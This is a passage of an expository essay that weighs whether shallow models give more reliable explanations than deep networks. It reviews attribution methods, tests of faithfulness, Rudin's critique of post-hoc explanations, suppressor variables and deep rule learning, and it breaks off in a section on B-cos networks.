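# Shallow Models, Deep Networks and the Reliability of Explanations

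## Depth, explanations and how faithfulness is measured

People rely more on approximate explanations to understand predictions from deeper neural networks than from shallow models. A shallow model may therefore be the better choice when they need to understand a prediction.

Machine learning researchers disagree about how far this argument holds. They disagree partly about facts, such as whether errors in an explanation grow with depth, and partly because they often mean different things by "shallow" models and "good" explanations.

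### Layers, depth and the word "shallow"

A machine-learning model is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image or the entries in a medical record, and returns a score, such as the strength of evidence for a disease. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called weights, until the scores fit a set of examples. In a neural network, the function is a chain of simpler functions called layers. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, write the chain as f(x) = f_L ∘ … ∘ f₁(x), where the first layer acts on the input x, the second acts on the result, and so on up to layer L. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes every sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Depth is the number of layers, L. Width is the number of units in a layer, where a unit is one weighted sum with its nonlinear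 function. The layers before the last one are called hidden layers.

Without the nonlinear function, depth would add nothing, because a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) for a weighted sum z. A unit is on when z is positive, and outputs z unchanged; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of units on and off, the network is a linear function of its input, so a ReLU network amounts to many linear models, each valid in its own region of input space.

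"Shallow" has no settled meaning. The shallowest models are linear models, which have no hidden layers. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) groups linear models with "shallow" decision trees, where the word refers to a short sequence of yes-or-no questions. Samek and colleagues mention linear models and shallow neural networks separately, and their simple example is a two-layer network. In work on image classifiers, the shallower model can be very large. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compares networks from ResNet-18 to ResNet-101, where the number gives the depth. Even ResNet-18 has 11.2 million parameters, too many for anyone to understand the model by looking at its weights. Evidence that ResNet-18 is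 easier or harder to explain than ResNet-101 is therefore of little use for judging how either compares with a linear model.

Depth is also not the same as size. DenseNet-121, another network that Cedro and Chlebus tested, is far deeper than ResNet-18 but has only 6.9 million parameters.

### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

A linear model computes f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, so feature i contributes exactly wᵢxᵢ to the score. If the weight on age is 0.5 and the patient is 40, age adds 20 points, which can be calculated without any further method. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* names this transparency as one of the main reasons linear models are so common in the sciences.

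Gambhir and colleagues call this kind of understanding intrinsic, meaning that the designer builds it into the model's form. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. Most post-hoc methods for deep networks produce an attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. In a civil engineering example from Samek and colleagues, a two-layer network predicts that a concrete mix will be weak. The attribution shows that the small amount of cement and the mix's young age lower the predicted strength, while the large amount of blast furnace slag raises it. These numbers help only a reader who knows what blast furnace slag does, and the same limit applies to linear models.

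An explanation is exact if it equals the quantity its definition specifies, computed without sampling, heuristics or a simplified stand-in for the model (usually called a surrogate). It is approximate if it estimates that quantity or describes a surrogate. For a linear model, the products wᵢxᵢ are exact. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel passes through thousands of units and depends on the other pixels, so no single weight captures it and each method has to define a substitute.

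### What the common methods compute

The oldest substitute for a linear model's weights is the gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from the observation that the size of a weight in a linear model gives the importance of its pixel. For a deep network, it instead uses the gradient ∂S/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the class score S changes with pixel i. A single backward pass computes this gradient exactly, but the linear function it describes approximates the network only in the immediate neighbourhood of the image.

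That neighbourhood can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how with a network of one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but the function is flat beyond x = 1. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, and x gets no credit for a change that it alone produced. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input:

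attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-unit example this gives x a score of 1, as it should. The exact scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice a program approximates the integral with a sum, and they found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of it. For a translation network, which they describe as highly nonlinear, they used 100 to 1,000 steps.

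*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) addresses a different complaint about gradients, that their heatmaps look noisy. It adds random noise to n copies of the image, computes the gradient map M for each copy and averages the maps, (1/n) Σ M(x + noise). Although each gradient is exact, their mean only estimates the true local average, which Smilkov and colleagues call intractable to compute directly. Their maps changed little beyond 50 copies, however.

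Two other methods send the output score backwards through the network using their own rules. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the first, known as LRP, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. In its simplest form, each unit k divides its relevance Rₖ among the units below it in proportion to their inputs to k. Unit j receives (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) × Rₖ, where aⱼ is the output of unit j, wⱼₖ is the connecting weight and zₖ is the sum of these products over all units feeding into k. Apart from bias terms, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, but the rule for dividing it is a heuristic, and practitioners choose different rules for different layers.

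*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) proposed DeepLIFT, which works with differences from a reference input. If a unit's input differs from its reference value by Δx and its output by Δy, the method uses the ratio Δy/Δx where ordinary backpropagation would use the slope. The contributions sum exactly to the change in the network's output. The division among features again follows a rule, and Shrikumar and colleagues describe the result as a fast approximation of Shapley values.

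Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperate. The features are the players. For feature i, one takes every subset S of the other features, asks how much the model's output v changes when i joins S, and averages the answers with fixed weights:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features. The definition is exact, but the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, from about a million for 20 features to more than a billion for 30. One must also decide how to represent an absent feature, for instance by setting it to zero. SHAP is a family of practical algorithms for models with too many features to enumerate every subset. Kernel SHAP, as Samek and colleagues describe it, evaluates the model on a sample of the subsets and fits a linear surrogate to the results. Models that add up one term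 per feature need no sampling. For example, if absent features are set to zero, the Shapley values of a linear model are the products wᵢxᵢ.

LIME generates altered copies of the input, records the network's output on each, and fits a small linear model, called a surrogate, to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The surrogate's coefficients are the explanation. They describe the surrogate exactly but only approximate the network's behavior, and Gambhir and colleagues warn that the result can change significantly depending on how the user alters the input and defines "close".

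Grad-CAM applies to image networks. It starts with the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which are grids that record where in the image the network has detected a pattern. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps, discards negative values and enlarges the result into a heatmap the size of the image. The gradients and feature maps are exact, but the heatmap is a coarse heuristic that leaves out the earlier layers' finer detail and, by design, any evidence against the class.

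An explanation is exact only relative to a definition, so two exact explanations of the same prediction can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zero and the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input and so alone determines the result. Shapley values give each feature one half, because neither can raise the minimum without the other. Both computations are correct, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one to the other is somewhat subjective.

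### Testing an explanation

People usually want an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model computes. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, survey more than 110 explanation methods for language models and find no agreed formal definition of faithfulness. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to its audience. A list of the features that a human expert would have used might be perfectly plausible and have nothing to do with the model, while a printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to read. A tidy heatmap may also be plausible without being faithful. Smilkov and colleagues concede that the scattered pixels in a raw gradient map may accurately describe how the network decides.

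Researchers disagree even about what an explanation should be faithful to. LRP and DeepLIFT can assign different scores to two networks that give identical outputs on every input, which Sundararajan and colleagues consider a defect. Lyu and colleagues disagree, pointing out that two sorting algorithms also give identical outputs, yet nobody expects the same explanation of how both work. They think an explanation should be faithful to the model's internal mechanism as well as its input-output behaviour.

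Pixel-flipping is the most direct test in wide use. One removes features in the order the explanation ranks them, starting with the highest, and records the model's output after each removal. The faster the output falls, the better the explanation has identified what the model relied on. But the output may fall only because an image with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data. Samek and colleagues saw a version of this when they used Integrated Gradients to choose which pixels to remove from a picture of a dog. With 10% of the pixels gone, the network had lost most of its confidence, although the picture looked almost intact to a human. Retraining the model on the damaged images removes the mismatch, but, as Lyu and colleagues note, the test is then of a different model.

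Another test replaces trained weights with random numbers. If the heatmap hardly changes, it cannot reflect what the model learned. Cedro and Chlebus randomise the weights of ten randomly chosen layers and report one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. Passing this test does not prove that a method is faithful, since a map may change greatly with the weights and still misrepresent what the model learned.

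Simple models are also useful for testing post-hoc explanation methods. In a logistic regression, which is a linear model with its output squeezed between 0 and 1, researchers can work out the right attribution from the weights and compare it with the one a post-hoc method produces. Lyu and colleagues recommend such tests, but only as sanity checks, because a method that succeeds on a transparent model may still fail on a deep one.

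Localisation scores instead measure how well a heatmap falls inside a mask, which experts draw around the region that ought to matter, such as an infected part of a lung. Cedro and Chlebus use Relevance Rank Accuracy, which is the share of the K highest-ranked pixels that lie within a mask of K pixels. A heatmap of random numbers would on average score the fraction of the image that the mask covers. In their datasets that fraction is about 30% for photographs of pets and 1.4% for X-rays of collapsed lungs, so a score of 0.3 would be no better than chance for the pet photographs but far better than chance for the X-rays.

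An unfaithful explanation can get a better localisation score than a faithful one, as an invented example shows. Suppose a linear model recognises butterflies from four patches of an image, two on the insect and two on the leaf beneath it. Each butterfly patch adds 0.5 to the score and each leaf patch adds 3, for a total of 7. The exact attribution is therefore 0.5, 0.5, 3 and 3. Its two top-ranked patches are both leaf and fall outside a mask around the butterfly, so its localisation score is 0. Yet removing those two patches cuts the model's output from 7 to 1, as one would expect if the explanation is faithful. A heatmap that highlighted the butterfly would get a perfect localisation score of 1, but removing its top two patches would lower the output only to 6.

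Real networks behave this way too. Sundararajan and colleagues report that Integrated Gradients highlighted leaf pixels in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, and they suggest that the setting may have contributed to the prediction. A deeper network may therefore have a lower localisation score either because the explanation method works less well on it or because the network has learned to use the background, and the mask alone is not enough to tell which.

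## The case for shallow models

When a heatmap of a deep network looks wrong, the fault may lie in the network or in the heatmap. People who prefer shallow models want to rule out the second possibility by using a model that needs no separate explanation. Avsec, Barekatain and colleagues (2017) write in *Modeling positional effects of regulatory sequences with spline transformations increases prediction accuracy* that researchers who want to interpret a model prefer shallow neural networks to deep ones "because their coefficients can be directly interpreted". They offer no evidence for this, but they did build such a network, and it gives a fair idea of the benefits and drawbacks of choosing a shallow model.

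### A shallow network that finds branchpoints

Cells cut stretches called introns out of their RNA. The first step involves one letter of the intron, the branchpoint, which usually lies 18 to 44 letters before the intron's end. Branchpoints are hard to locate by experiment, so biologists try to predict them. Avsec and colleagues used 52,800 known branchpoints and 933,739 other positions, and kept about a fifth for testing. For each position, the models received the 11 surrounding letters and the distances to nearby landmarks.

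They trained a deep and a shallow neural network. Both pass each distance through a spline, a smooth curve whose shape the network learns. They also scan the letters with filters, small grids of weights that respond to particular sequences. The shallow network has fewer hidden layers and only one filter.

Avsec and colleagues scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more real branchpoints with fewer false alarms. Random guessing would score about 0.05 on these data. The deep network scored 0.651. The best earlier model, branchpointer, which combines two non-neural methods, scored 0.640. A logistic regression scored 0.502, or 0.419 without the distances. The shallow network's score, which appears only in a plot, was lower than those of the deep network and branchpointer but compared well with the logistic regression's.

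The shallow network is less accurate, but its workings can be inspected. Its distance curves show how much a given distance raises or lowers the odds of a branchpoint, and they closely resembled the measured distribution of branchpoints. Its single filter matched the letters that usually surround a branchpoint. The curves are better evidence than the filter, because Avsec and colleagues set the filter to the known branchpoint pattern before training, whereas the deep network's filters started from random numbers. Training could have pulled the shallow network's filter away from that pattern and did not, but the network never had to find the pattern itself.

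### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind the preference comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A coefficient in a shallow model is part of the computation, so a person who reads it knows what the model does with that input.
2. A post-hoc explanation comes from a second model or a separate calculation, which can be wrong about the first.
3. Added layers remove the direct reading, because the effect of one input then depends on the values of the others.
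4. Therefore, the deeper the model, the more people depend on approximate explanations.

Premise 1 is true by definition for a linear model, although the weights can mislead readers when inputs are correlated. It holds for Avsec and colleagues' shallow network only because that network combines its curves and its filter in a simple way. Premise 2 is partly true by definition, but how often such explanations are wrong is an empirical question.

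The argument is most vulnerable at premise 3. Mathematically, one hidden layer of nonlinear units is enough to stop a single weight from capturing an input's effect. Whether fifty layers make this problem worse than five do is a separate question, to be answered partly by experiments and partly by theorems about how hard exact explanations are to compute. The conclusion depends on the problem getting worse as layers are added, but the definitions establish only that it begins with the first hidden layer.

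Even premise 1 guarantees less than it seems to. In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) studied decision trees and decision lists, which most researchers regard as readable. They define an explanation as a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take, and from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. In one of their examples, a tree with five features classifies tic-tac-toe positions, and for a particular input, two of the features are enough to determine the prediction. A person who follows the branches from the root to the prediction may list other features that make no difference. They report that this redundancy can be arbitrarily large and was often significant in their experiments.

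They still see good reason to use such models, because a program can compute the irreducible explanation exactly and, in practice, quickly. In their view, this exactness is a greater advantage of simple models than what a person can see by looking at them.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

The best-known defence of readable models is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Rudin treats an explanation as a second model that imitates a black box, and writes that "Explanations must be wrong." If the imitation matched the black box on every input, people could use the imitation, which they understand, and discard the black box. So if they still need the black box, the imitation must differ from it on some inputs. Rudin adds that an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time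 is wrong 10% of the time, and that a user who cannot tell which cases are wrong has no reason to trust either the explanation or the black box.

An imitation can reproduce most of a model's predictions using features that the model doesn't use, so matching the outputs is not enough to explain the model. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

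Rudin makes a related complaint about heatmaps. For one photograph of a dog, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them.

The argument from perfect imitation is convincing for surrogates meant to stand in for a whole model, but it does not apply to explanations of single predictions. The coefficients of a ReLU network's linear piece around a given input describe the network exactly in that region, even though they could not replace the whole network.

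Rudin objects to black boxes rather than to depth itself. Rudin says that deep networks tend to be black boxes because they are "highly recursive", but also counts a simple formula as a black box if a company keeps it secret. Rudin recommends a model whose form the designer has constrained to suit the subject, and such a model may have many layers. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, share Rudin's distrust of post-hoc approximations but still use neural networks. Their model uses a separate small network for each feature and each chosen pair of features, then adds up the results. An actuary can plot exactly what each small network contributes to the predicted claims without understanding its weights.

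### LIME and SHAP against known answers

Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang examined how often post-hoc explanations are wrong by testing LIME and SHAP on models whose exact reasoning they could extract (*Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models*).

In their first experiment, they trained ReLU networks with two layers of 20 units on the records of 1,000 German credit applicants. A program split each network into its linear pieces, and the piece covering a given applicant gave the exact ranking of the 20 features. They varied the penalty on the weights to produce networks with between 11 and 634 pieces. They then compared the exact rankings with those from LIME and SHAP for 50 applicants.

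Agreement fell steadily as the number of pieces grew. At 634 pieces, LIME put on average only 12.8% of the top five features in the right place, and SHAP 18.8%. The two methods also agreed less with each other. On a stricter measure, which requires the same place and the same sign, their agreement dropped from 0.820 at 11 pieces to 0.244 at 634.

This strongly supports premise 2, with some reservations. The networks with more than about 150 pieces had begun to overfit, so a careful modeller would not have chosen the one with 634. Part of the mismatch may also come from differing definitions, because the exact ranking describes one linear piece, whereas removing features for SHAP can move the input into other pieces. Having more pieces creates more opportunities for this kind of disagreement.

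The experiment also doesn't test the effect of depth, because every network had two layers. Sun and colleagues' second experiment is more of a problem for the shallow-model argument. They trained up to four kinds of model on each of ten datasets, which ranged from house prices to breast cancer. One was the same sort of ReLU network, and the other three were additive models, which sum separate contributions from features or pairs of features. They compared the LIME and SHAP rankings with the exact ranking, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. LIME's agreement with the exact ranking was highest on the ReLU network in nine of the ten datasets, and SHAP's was highest there in seven.

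The gap was sometimes very large. On data about toxicity in water, LIME scored 0.998 for the ReLU network and −0.041 for a generalised additive model, which has no hidden layers and adds together one smooth curve per feature. Sun and colleagues suggest that the explanation methods work well on functions made of linear pieces and less well on smooth curves or steps. So LIME may describe a model very badly even when a person can read that model directly. That is a good reason not to use LIME on such a model, but it also means that the errors of post-hoc methods do not simply increase with the number of layers.

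Sun and colleagues conclude that people in high-risk fields should use models with exact interpretations. If a black box is inevitable, they recommend a small ReLU network.

### Whether accuracy has to suffer

The four steps justify using a shallow model only if it also predicts well enough, and the evidence on that depends heavily on the data.

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. The claim mainly concerns structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as age or number of arrests. Rudin writes that, after sensible preprocessing, logistic regression and short rule lists often do about as well on such data as deep networks. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and fixing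 those led to significant improvements.

Rudin's most quoted example is again about COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a rival model that can be stated in full in one sentence: predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. This result is embarrassing for the sellers of COMPAS, but it is weak evidence about depth because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owners published it. Rudin also reports that standard and interpretable machine-learning methods predict reoffending about equally well, which is more relevant evidence.

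A later paper, *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement*, also describes the superiority of black boxes as a myth that is partly to blame for the marketing of post-hoc explanations. Laub and colleagues report that their additive model predicted better than the alternatives in most of their comparisons, which included black-box methods.

The case for shallow models is weaker outside tabular data. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. In genomics, Avsec and colleagues' logistic regression lost to the deep network on all three of their tasks, even when both had the distance information. Besides the branchpoint result, it scored 0.677 against 0.776 and 0.660 against 0.835 on two datasets on where proteins bind to RNA. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues more generally that intrinsically explainable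 algorithms cannot adequately model many interesting problems. It also cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque.

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, defends interpretable models in medicine but notes that Rudin's argument about accuracy is empirical, so a new architecture could overturn it for any given task. Where a deep network performs astonishingly well, Grote doubts that a regression or a decision tree will be an equal substitute, and favours deep networks with some readable parts. One such network compares suspicious areas of a mammogram with typical examples it has learned. It came within about 0.07 of radiologists, who scored 0.91 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing, but Grote notes that it is unclear how accurate the network is compared with an unconstrained deep network.

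Some philosophers would drop the demand for explanations and test medical models in randomised trials, as regulators test drugs. Grote replies that a model's performance carries over to new settings less reliably than a drug's. A system for detecting diabetic eye disease had beaten specialists during training, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because the lighting was poor. For high-risk settings, Grote prefers a stable model that people understand reasonably well to one that performs brilliantly but can go badly wrong.

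### Useful falsehoods

Several philosophers accept that post-hoc explanations are inaccurate but deny that this makes them worthless. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, answers the objection that an explanation model probably gives no significant understanding of a black box because it computes a different function and matches the black box imperfectly. He rejects this inference because scientists learn a great deal from models that deliberately misdescribe their subject. His example for LIME is a classifier that told wolves from huskies. LIME's linear surrogate was far simpler than the classifier, but it revealed that the classifier was relying on snow in the background, which a developer would need to know.

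This shows that a false explanation can help, but not when to expect it to. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, uses two examples to try to separate helpful falsehoods from harmful ones. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they never interacted. At low pressure and high temperature their interactions hardly affect the result, so the falsehood does no harm and even makes clear what matters. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that deposits from roads spread only 5 km and those from farms much further. The 5 km limit overstated the farms' share of the pollution, and the modellers later removed it. Sullivan applies a theory of idealisation on which a simplification may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome.

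By that standard, Sullivan finds that the leading feature-importance methods commonly fail. Sun and colleagues' results support this, since a method that puts most of the top five features in the wrong place has distorted what it was supposed to preserve. The reply therefore refutes Rudin's claim that a false explanation is bad because it is false, but much of the practical complaint about LIME and SHAP still holds.

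### From the model to the world

Scientists often want to understand more than their model; Avsec and colleagues, for example, wanted to learn about RNA. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argued that approximate explanations can provide such understanding if researchers acknowledge the approximation and test the explanations against evidence. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, gave these explanations a smaller role, as a source of hypotheses that need outside support.

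Their argument starts from two things researchers can check: whether a model's predictions match what happens, and whether an explanation matches the model. Neither check establishes that the model works the way the phenomenon does. Oh and Jin describe networks that detected a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. Heatmaps correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. These markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The heatmaps presented the markers and the lungs in the same way, so people needed to know about radiology and where the images came from to see that only the lungs were evidence of disease.

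More testing does not always reveal what a model relies on. If patients' positioning for X-rays matched their diagnosis in every hospital researchers could reach, a model that used positioning would make the same predictions as one that used signs of disease, and no test on data from those hospitals could tell them apart. Even a model that was right about every possible input might reach its answers by a different process from the one that produces the outcomes in nature.

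Oh and Jin write about opaque models, but the same reasoning applies to shallow ones. The coefficients of a linear model are a perfectly faithful explanation of it, but a linear model can put weight on a hospital's markers as easily as a deep network can. Its users would know exactly how much weight, which may help them notice the problem, but they could not tell from the coefficient alone that the marker has nothing to do with disease.

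If designers build knowledge of the phenomenon into a model's structure, a faithful explanation of the model may describe the world correctly. Oh and Jin reply that the knowledge then came from the designers. Avsec and colleagues' filter is a mild case, since the pattern a reader finds in it is the one they put there before training. Their distance curves have better support, because the molecular machinery that cuts the RNA constrains where branchpoints can lie, which gives biologists a separate reason to expect them at those distances.

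## The case that depth is not what makes a model hard to explain

The argument for shallow models assumes that people can read a shallow model correctly but can only approximate how a deep network makes its predictions. Both assumptions have counterexamples. Some linear models are too large to read or are easy to misread, and some deep networks split every prediction exactly into contributions from the input features.

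### What it takes to read a model

Many researchers assume that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objected that they rarely define "interpretable", and distinguished three meanings. People can simulate a model if they can work through every calculation from the input and weights in a reasonable time. They can understand its parts if each input, weight and calculation has a plain meaning, as when a node in a decision tree stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. They can understand its training if they know how the learning algorithm behaves, for example that it always reaches the same solution.

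Lipton agrees that the training of linear models is easier to understand, because it provably converges to a unique solution. Deep networks have no such guarantee on new problems.

Whether a person can simulate a model depends heavily on its size. A linear model with 10,000 features needs 10,000 multiplications for each prediction. A network with five inputs, one hidden layer of four units and one output has 24 weights, not counting biases, so a person could work through it on paper. Lipton makes the same comparison without figures and adds that long rule lists and deep decision trees may also be less transparent than a compact neural network.

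Understanding a model's parts depends on understanding its features. Deep networks usually take raw or lightly processed data, such as a series of heart-rate readings. To predict as well, a linear model often needs features that experts have engineered from those readings, and its weights mean little to someone who doesn't understand those features. Lipton cites work on medical records in which linear models performed nearly as well as a recurrent neural network only when they used features without a plain meaning.

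The weights on plain features can be hard to interpret too. In a model that predicts flu, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Without those features, vaccination can partly stand in for age or weak immunity.

Lipton's paper is conceptual and includes no test of how well people read either kind of model. Defenders of shallow models can also reply that nobody recommends a linear model with 10,000 features to someone who wants to understand it. The one-sentence rule that CORELS found for predicting arrests is a fairer example of what they recommend. The network with 24 weights is easy to simulate, but its hidden units may still have no meaning that anyone can put into words. Lipton's comparison shows that size and the choice of features matter as well as depth, but not that depth is irrelevant.

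### A large weight on an uninformative feature

A linear model can mislead people even if it is tiny. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two sensors. The first records a brain signal s mixed with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. The other records only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d
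x₂ = d

Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the signal exactly, because x₁ − x₂ = (s + d) − d = s. This optimal predictor is a linear model with a weight of 1 on x₁ and −1 on x₂, so the two sensors look equally important. Yet x₂ on its own contains no information about s.

Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor. Its weight can be larger than the informative feature's. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* describes a general version in which the disturbance reaches the two sensors at different strengths. If x₂ picks it up at a tenth of the strength, so that x₂ = 0.1d, the best predictor is x₁ − 10x₂.

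Haufe and colleagues also work through a noisier case, in which a classifier separates two experimental conditions. The first channel correlates with the condition at 0.83, and the second at only 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first. They warn that a surgeon who took such weights as a map of a brain function might cut in the wrong place.

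The weight of −1 still describes the model accurately, because the model subtracts x₂ and would predict worse without it. It misleads only people who read it as a description of the data and assume that a feature with a large weight must be related to the signal. The example therefore doesn't refute the premise that a coefficient shows what a model does with an input, but neuroscientists usually read coefficients to learn about the brain.

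The weight on x₂ is easy to misread, even as a description of the model. It means the output falls by 1 if x₂ rises by 1 while x₁ stays the same. But in these data a stronger heartbeat raises both recordings, and the output doesn't change.

For linear models, researchers can remedy this by reporting how strongly each feature covaries with the model's output instead of reporting the weights. In the example, the output equals s, so if the signal and the disturbance are independent, x₂ has zero covariance with the output and x₁ does not. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies this correction to a model that predicts from connections between brain regions, on the grounds that its raw weights reflect what is best for prediction and not what each connection contributes.

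Suppressors are no reason to prefer a deep network, because they cause the same problem in nonlinear models. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) lists gradients, LRP, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP among the methods that give importance to suppressors. It also notes that generalised additive models, which many people consider readable, can mislead in the same way. Pixel-flipping does not expose the problem, because removing x₂ makes the predictions worse and a method that ranks x₂ highly therefore passes the test. This is the correct result if the test is meant to measure faithfulness to the model.

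They also describe how this could matter in practice. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model may use age to work out whether a patient's reading is unusual, and give age a weight even though it is unrelated to the disease. Similarly, a hiring model may put weight on a protected attribute such as sex to remove its influence from another feature. An auditor who saw only the weight could mistake that for discrimination.

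Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a model unambiguously without knowing how its data arose, however simple the model is. They concede that small models have fewer features to investigate. That is a real advantage, but much less than many people expect from being able to read the coefficients.

### Rules built from other rules

Depth can make a description shorter, because a model with several layers can define a concept once and reuse it. *An Empirical Investigation Into Deep and Shallow Rule Learning* (Beck and Fürnkranz, 2021) illustrates this with parity, which is whether the number of true attributes is odd or even. A flat list needs a separate rule for every combination that qualifies, or 16 rules for five attributes. A layered rule set needs only 8, because it first defines the parity of the last two attributes, uses the result to define the parity of the last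 three, and so on. In general, R attributes take 2^(R−1) flat rules but 2(R − 1) layered ones, so ten attributes take 512 flat rules or 18 layered ones.

One experiment tested whether layered rules are also easier to learn, using networks whose units are logical ANDs and ORs and whose weights are either on or off. The shallow network had one hidden layer of 20 units, each representing a rule, and the deep networks had three or five hidden layers. The same algorithm trained all of them by repeatedly switching whichever weight most improved accuracy.

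On 20 artificial datasets, the shallow network averaged 93.9% accuracy, compared with 95.0% for the network with three hidden layers and 94.7% for the one with five. Each deep network beat the shallow one on 15 of the 20. On nine real datasets, the network with five hidden layers was the most accurate on five, and the other two networks on two each. The shallow network was much less accurate on car ratings (85.7%, against about 90% for the deep networks) but more accurate on tic-tac-toe positions (95.4%, against 92.0% and 89.6%).

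These results are only modest evidence for depth. Beck and Fürnkranz used random deep rule networks to label the artificial data, which may have helped the deep learners, although they made sure that 20 flat rules would always be enough. Two established methods, RIPPER, which learns flat rules, and CART, which learns decision trees, averaged 95.9% and 96.4% on the same data, beating every network. The experiment therefore compares depths under one rather weak training algorithm.

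Beck and Fürnkranz also looked at what the networks had learned on one artificial dataset by rewriting each network as a flat list of rules. The true concept took 16 rules, the five-layer network took 10, and the three-layer and shallow networks took 8 each. Five of the five-layer network's rules appeared word for word in the true concept, compared with two of the three-layer network's and one of the shallow network's.

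In its original layered form, however, the five-layer network remained hard to interpret even after the researchers had removed its redundant parts. At one point it combined the concept "h but not e" with several others and produced "h but not e" again. The three-layer network had stopped using its last two layers, so it was effectively a shallow model. The researchers concluded that the gain in accuracy came "at the cost of interpretability". Parity proves that good intermediate concepts can shorten a description enormously, but this training algorithm did not find concepts that made its networks easier to read.

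### Collapsing a deep network into one linear map

Some researchers have instead designed deep networks so that each prediction has an exact summary. An ordinary ReLU network nearly has one already. As Arya, Rao and colleagues explain in *B-cosification* (2024), such a network computes y(x) = W(x)x + b(x) for every input x. The matrix W(x) holds one weight per feature for each class, and the gradient gives these weights exactly. The remainder b(x) comes from the biases, constants that the layers add to their weighted sums.

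This summary has two weaknesses. The remainder belongs to no feature, so the features' contributions do not add up to the output. The weights in W(x) are correct, but people can seldom make sense of them. They are the same gradients that produce noisy heatmaps.

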